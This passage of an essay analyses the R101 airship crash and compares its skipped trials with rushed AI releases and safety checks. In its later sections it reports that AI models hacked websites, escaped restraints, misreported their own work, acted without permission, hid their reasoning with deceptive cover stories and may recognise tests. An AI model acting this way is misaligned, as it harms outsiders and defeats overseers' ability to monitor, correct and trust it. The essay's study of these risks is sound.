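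The two men were defending their own office's design, but another argument supports the same conclusion. By Lawton's figures, a ship 10 tons heavy flies about 13 degrees nose up, which Richmond and Rope could hardly have missed, while one 4 tons heavy flies little more than one degree nose up. A slow leak could therefore have used up part of the ship's reserve unnoticed, but probably not enough to bring it down.

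Teed suggested that the cover never tore, and that the gasbags had instead rubbed against the girders as the ship rolled, leaving rows of small holes that suddenly joined into long rips. The hydrogen would then have escaped into the space under the cover. This fits McWade's warning about chafing. Teed was right that there was no physical evidence of a torn cover, but there is none for his rows of holes either. Davison notes that gas in an airship is at low pressure, so slits alone would not empty a bag quickly, although he allows that many slits together might.

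An intact cover might also help explain the steep impact. Cave-Browne-Cave argued in 1962 that gas escaping from the front bags, with 4 tons of lift, could flow about 500 feet to the tail once the nose dropped. This would produce a nose-down turning moment of about 2,000 ton-feet, nearly twice the figure in Lawton's reconstruction. Davison finds this unlikely if the top of the cover had torn open, because the gas would have left the ship, but that objection does not apply to Teed's version.

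### The new watch

Some Cardington staff blamed Steff, who was arguably the least experienced officer aboard. A coxswain who had just taken over also needed time to get the feel of the ship. The court found no fault with the crew, but accepted that the change of watch and the weather might have made a quick recovery impossible.

The main criticism is that Steff slowed the engines when he should have increased their power. The elevators and the lift from forward motion both depend on speed, and the laboratory's calculations suggested that the ship could have regained height if its engines had stayed at cruising power. In Simpson's simulation, full power had only a modest chance of saving the ship, and only if the crew acted almost at once. They had no way of knowing this. A passage by the German airship captain Hugo Eckener in the US Navy's airship manual advised stopping all engines if a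 bow-heavy ship could not hold its height. Steff came down gently, as that advice intended. His decision may have removed a small chance of escape, but it does not explain the first dive.

### What the missing tests could have found

The R101 crashed about seven and a half hours after it left the mast, while the trial on 1 October had lasted nearly seventeen. Flying the full 24 hours in the same quiet weather might therefore have shown very little. The trial lacked rough air, heavy rain and high speed, and it was not followed by the structural inspection that Irwin had planned.

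A long flight in rough weather would have had a good chance of revealing chafed gasbags, if someone had then searched them for holes. It might also have shown that the valves were leaking. Cave-Browne-Cave thought a simple counterweight would have fixed the valves completely, and that the staff would have fitted one if they had had time.

It is harder to say whether more testing would have exposed a weakness in the old cover at the nose. At the 80 miles an hour that Irwin had planned, the air would have pressed on it about 1.7 times as hard as at Lawton's cruising speed. A full-speed run in calm air might have split very weak fabric, but the crew would have learned little about how the cover behaved when soaked and hit by gusts. Inspecting the cover and testing the strength of pieces cut from the nose would have been safer and perhaps more useful.

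A brittle cable could have gone unnoticed through all of this testing. Lawton suggests that hydrogen had weakened the steel before the crash, and such damage isn't always visible. The cable might have held through a long trial and failed only when the coxswain pulled the elevators fully up at speed. To find the weakness on the ground, someone would have had to suspect the cable and test a used length of it until it broke.

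More flying would also have given the R101's crew practice. The R100's crew took three hours to get their ship to its mast after its first flight, but only about forty minutes by the end of its flights. Norway wrote that they had learned this through "numerous mistakes". More wind-tunnel experiments, which needed no flying, would have been useful too. The laboratory's staff wrote in 1931 that the extra bay alone was reason enough to want them before the R101 left for India.

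None of this could have removed the danger altogether. If the cover was too weak for a gale, testing it in one could have destroyed the ship over Bedfordshire, a risk Higgins had refused to take in 1929. The court wrote of a torn cover that "no amount of care could assure that it would never happen again". Gratton nevertheless calls the loss avoidable, partly because British aviation already had a relevant lesson. In 1928 an Imperial Airways airliner crashed on a test flight at Croydon, killing four employees who were riding as passengers. The coroner recommended against carrying passengers on test flights, and the airline agreed.

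The R101 was carrying 12 passengers as well as its 42 officers and crew. Trials in gradually worse weather, without the passengers, would still have put the crew at risk. But the crew could have flown the trials by day, close to Cardington and with more height to spare. The R33's crew had brought their ship home with an empty gasbag in those conditions.

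## How well does the R101 compare with the race to release AI systems?

People who compare AI with an airship usually choose the Hindenburg, the German passenger airship that burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford University, did so in the Guardian in February 2026, saying that the fire had left airships "a dead technology" and that a similar moment was a real risk for AI. Landymore quotes his reasons in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*. Wooldridge thinks AI holds great promise but developers have not tested it thoroughly enough, and he called the commercial pressure on them "unbearable".

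Wooldridge had in mind events such as a lethal software update for self-driving cars, or an AI decision that destroys a large company. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) reports that he expects something of this kind to happen. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), however, records that he stressed in a lecture that month that he was not criticising AI.

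Other writers have compared AI with other disasters. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, reports a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and *The Titanic Disaster and the Conundrum of AI Safety* draws lessons from the sinking. The R101 seems to have played almost no part in the debate.

The R101 is still a better example of skipped testing than the Hindenburg. It left for India after a single shortened trial flight following its rebuilding, whereas the Hindenburg had regularly carried passengers across the Atlantic before it burned. Everyone knew that hydrogen was flammable, and one more trial flight would have taught the Hindenburg's owners nothing new about it. Wooldridge's description fits the R101 less well in another respect, because the pressure on the R101 came from a government rather than a market.

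### Deadlines

Thomson chose the week of the R101's departure to suit his own plans and the Imperial Conference. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers days instead of the months they once had.

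That same month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets which safeguards a model needs. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the company said it might change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. The Air Ministry never wrote down anything so explicit about when outside pressure could justify loosening a safeguard.

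OpenAI has since slowed down more than once. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had paused some of its development work for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Separately, a coming model called Astra had shown early signs of reaching the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing at that level, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had never before paused development for safety.

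On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns during testing. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference.

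Thomson did the opposite in July 1930, insisting on the schedule even after he learned it had no slack. But OpenAI had an easier choice, because it already had other models on sale and could put the work into a safer successor, while Thomson had one airship for the India route and one conference to return to. Zeff also calls such cancellations rare, so this example is weak evidence of how often a company will give up its date. After the August pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that market pressure would help determine how long the new caution lasted.

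### Warnings

The most serious written warnings about the R101 seem never to have reached Thomson. Staff at AI companies have been much more vocal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Employees also told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

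Some have gone public under their own names. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people want), then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports both statements, although Franzen is more worried about people using AI to hurt each other.

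The heads of the companies know about these fears and partly share them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that month for companies to slow the improvement of AI, admit outside evaluators and agree on common safety standards. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also called for a slowdown. Ferguson (2026) quotes Amodei in *AIpocalypse Now* and distrusts how quickly nearly everyone agreed.

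Employees at these companies complain that their executives have heard the warnings and may discount them. This is closer to what Colmore did with McWade's letter, which he read, answered and set aside, than to officials softening bad news until it barely reached the top. The evidence is thinner than in Colmore's case, because Mills's sources are anonymous and mostly describe what they fear executives will do, whereas McWade's letter and Colmore's reply both survive. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is also a documented case in which researchers objected and got their way.

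Both companies answered Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe". Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

### Who can say no?

Moore-Brabazon wanted someone on the Air Council independent enough to veto a project that was not ready. OpenAI has had a similar check on paper since September 2024, when it gave a board committee the authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Peters, who reported the change for The Verge, names Zico Kolter as the committee's chair.

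The company has since added more checks. In late September 2026, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, it stopped training its most advanced models. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI now trains its models without a live internet connection. It also wants each major training run to have a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

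OpenAI imposes all of these checks on itself, and a company can drop its own rules. Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* summarises Anthropic's argument that the world ends up less safe if one company stops while its rivals race on. The argument could be right, but it also means a company's promise to stop may depend on what its competitors are doing.

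Outside checks are still weak in the United States. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to a Californian law and the European Union's AI Act, so the company has some legal duties. In August 2026 the federal government briefed companies on its plan for reviewing models, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) listed basic open questions, including how long a review would take and who would do it. In a post shared alongside BBC's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed the cancellation but added that without mandatory testing standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing".

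Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors who can report a fault but cannot stop a release would be in much the same position as McWade, except that they would not share an employer with the people they inspect. Three proposals in Congress go further by letting the government block a dangerous model. None had become law by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

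### One ship and many models

The R101 was a single ship, and its builders could learn how it behaved on a long flight in bad weather only by risking the ship and its crew. AI companies release new models often and can start with a restricted version. In June 2026, Anthropic released a safer form of Mythos, its model most capable of cyberattacks, and one of its product managers told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". A company that runs a model on its own computers can also change or withdraw it after release. Short testing is therefore less dangerous when a model's faults show up early and do limited harm.

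On the other hand, a fault in a widely used AI model is present everywhere the model is used. Macrae's *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, a paper on what AI governance can learn from air crash investigators, gives the example of a biased diagnostic system that could affect the care of many patients.

### A ministry and its rivals

No competitor was about to reach India before the R101. Its sister ship had the Atlantic route, and a postponement would have embarrassed Thomson and perhaps lost him some support in Parliament, but no customers. An AI company that waits may lose business to one that does not, which is why Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge has some force. This competition reduces the value of a single company's restraint and increases the value of rules that bind all of them.

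A government department rushed the R101's trials with no hope of profit, the motive Thomson had warned about in 1924. This is evidence against the idea that removing commercial rivals would solve the problem. A state-run AI project could also rush its tests if ministers had promised results by a certain date.

### Tests that a model can recognise

It is doubtful whether longer trials would have found the R101's fatal fault, but flying in rough air would at least have put real loads on its fabric. Unlike an airship, an AI model might behave better because it is being inspected. Researchers have monitored models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before acting, and Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden this reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story". If a model can detect that it is being tested, several more weeks of the same tests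 may make its developers more confident without showing how it will behave elsewhere.

Engineers in 1930 also had strength rules, which were strict enough to account for much of the R101's excess weight, while AI developers have no settled equivalent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

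Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than it would have been for an airship. This is a reason to be more careful about release, but it weakens the lesson that developers should just test for longer, because they also need tests that a model cannot recognize as tests.

### Who gets hurt

The R101 killed only people aboard it, including most of the officials who had approved the flight. AI models, by contrast, have already harmed outsiders before release. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped their restraints during training and testing and hacked into commercial and government websites. Cancelling a release does not prevent this kind of harm, because it happens earlier.

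Hinton's comparison with Chernobyl is closer here. The reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test and contaminated land far beyond the plant. Developers have to make it safe to test a dangerous AI model before they can usefully ask for more testing.

### Disasters that people remember

The R101 is famous because it crashed. The R100 flew to Canada and back in the summer of 1930 despite similar doubts about its cover, and hardly anyone tells its story as a lesson about testing. If people collect only the rushed projects that ended in disaster, rushing will always look fatal. To measure how much danger rushing adds, they would also need to count the rushed projects that succeeded and the careful ones that failed.

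Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty careful first voyages ends in disaster, compared with one in five rushed ones. Rushing then makes disaster four times as likely, yet four out of five rushed voyages still arrive safely. Two British airships are far too few to estimate the real rates, and accident reports alone can't supply them because they omit the safe voyages. The public record on AI is similarly lopsided, since outsiders tend to hear about a cancelled release or a serious incident but not about a hurried test that happened to be good enough.

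The R101 is more useful for showing how a deadline can take priority over a trial than for estimating how often this leads to disaster. A surviving letter in which a minister insists on a date would be evidence of pressure even if the airship had returned safely.

### Can one disaster end a technology?

Wooldridge also claims that a single disaster can end the use of a technology. The R101 crash did not immediately end the use of airships in Britain. On 14 May 1931, seven months after the crash, MacDonald told the Commons that airships had "neither proved a failure nor achieved an assured success". He ruled out building more for the time being, but did not want to give them up.

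According to the UK Parliament's record of the debate, MacDonald proposed to keep a small research organisation at Cardington and put the R100 back into flying condition, though it would make no "long-distance spectacular flights". Researchers would use the airship to check the results of experiments on models, and it would keep a crew and some skilled workers in practice. The plan would cost at most £140,000 a year, and the government would review it after three or four years. Closing everything except a records office would cost about £20,000 a year, and the government's Economy Committee preferred that on purely financial grounds. MacDonald thought closure would save only £80,000 to £90,000 in the following year, after the state paid the workers unemployment benefit.

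Hoare, the former Conservative Air Minister, also wanted a middle course. He read the Simon report as showing that nothing was wrong with airships as such.

The crash had still done lasting damage. It killed nearly all of the government's leading airship experts, and the workforce at Cardington had fallen from 860 to 380. The small programme that remained was easy to cut. In August 1931, during a Depression-era financial crisis, the government cancelled it and scrapped the R100 without flying it again. Aeroplanes were also weakening the case for airships. In 1929, about eighteen months before the R101 set out, Imperial Airways had started carrying passengers and mail between London and Karachi, though the journey involved many stops and a stretch by train.

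Other countries made their own decisions about airships. France and Italy had suspended development by May 1931, but Germany and the United States were continuing. The newest American ship, the USS Akron, is the subject of Weintraub's *American Hindenburg* (2025). It used helium, which does not burn, but its crash in 1933 killed 73 people, more than died on the R101 or the Hindenburg. Germany still put the Hindenburg into service three years later. The design podcast 99% Invisible suggests that the Hindenburg fire may have been only the "final nail in the coffin" for airships.

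When Britain gave up airships, it had lost most of its airship experts, the economy was in a slump, and another kind of aircraft was taking over the work airships did. AI is in a much stronger position. Landymore puts investment in it at over a trillion dollars, several competing companies have the expertise to build it, and no other technology is ready to replace it. A disaster could still turn the public against particular products or lead to much stricter rules, but Britain's experience gives little reason to expect that one accident would end AI development.
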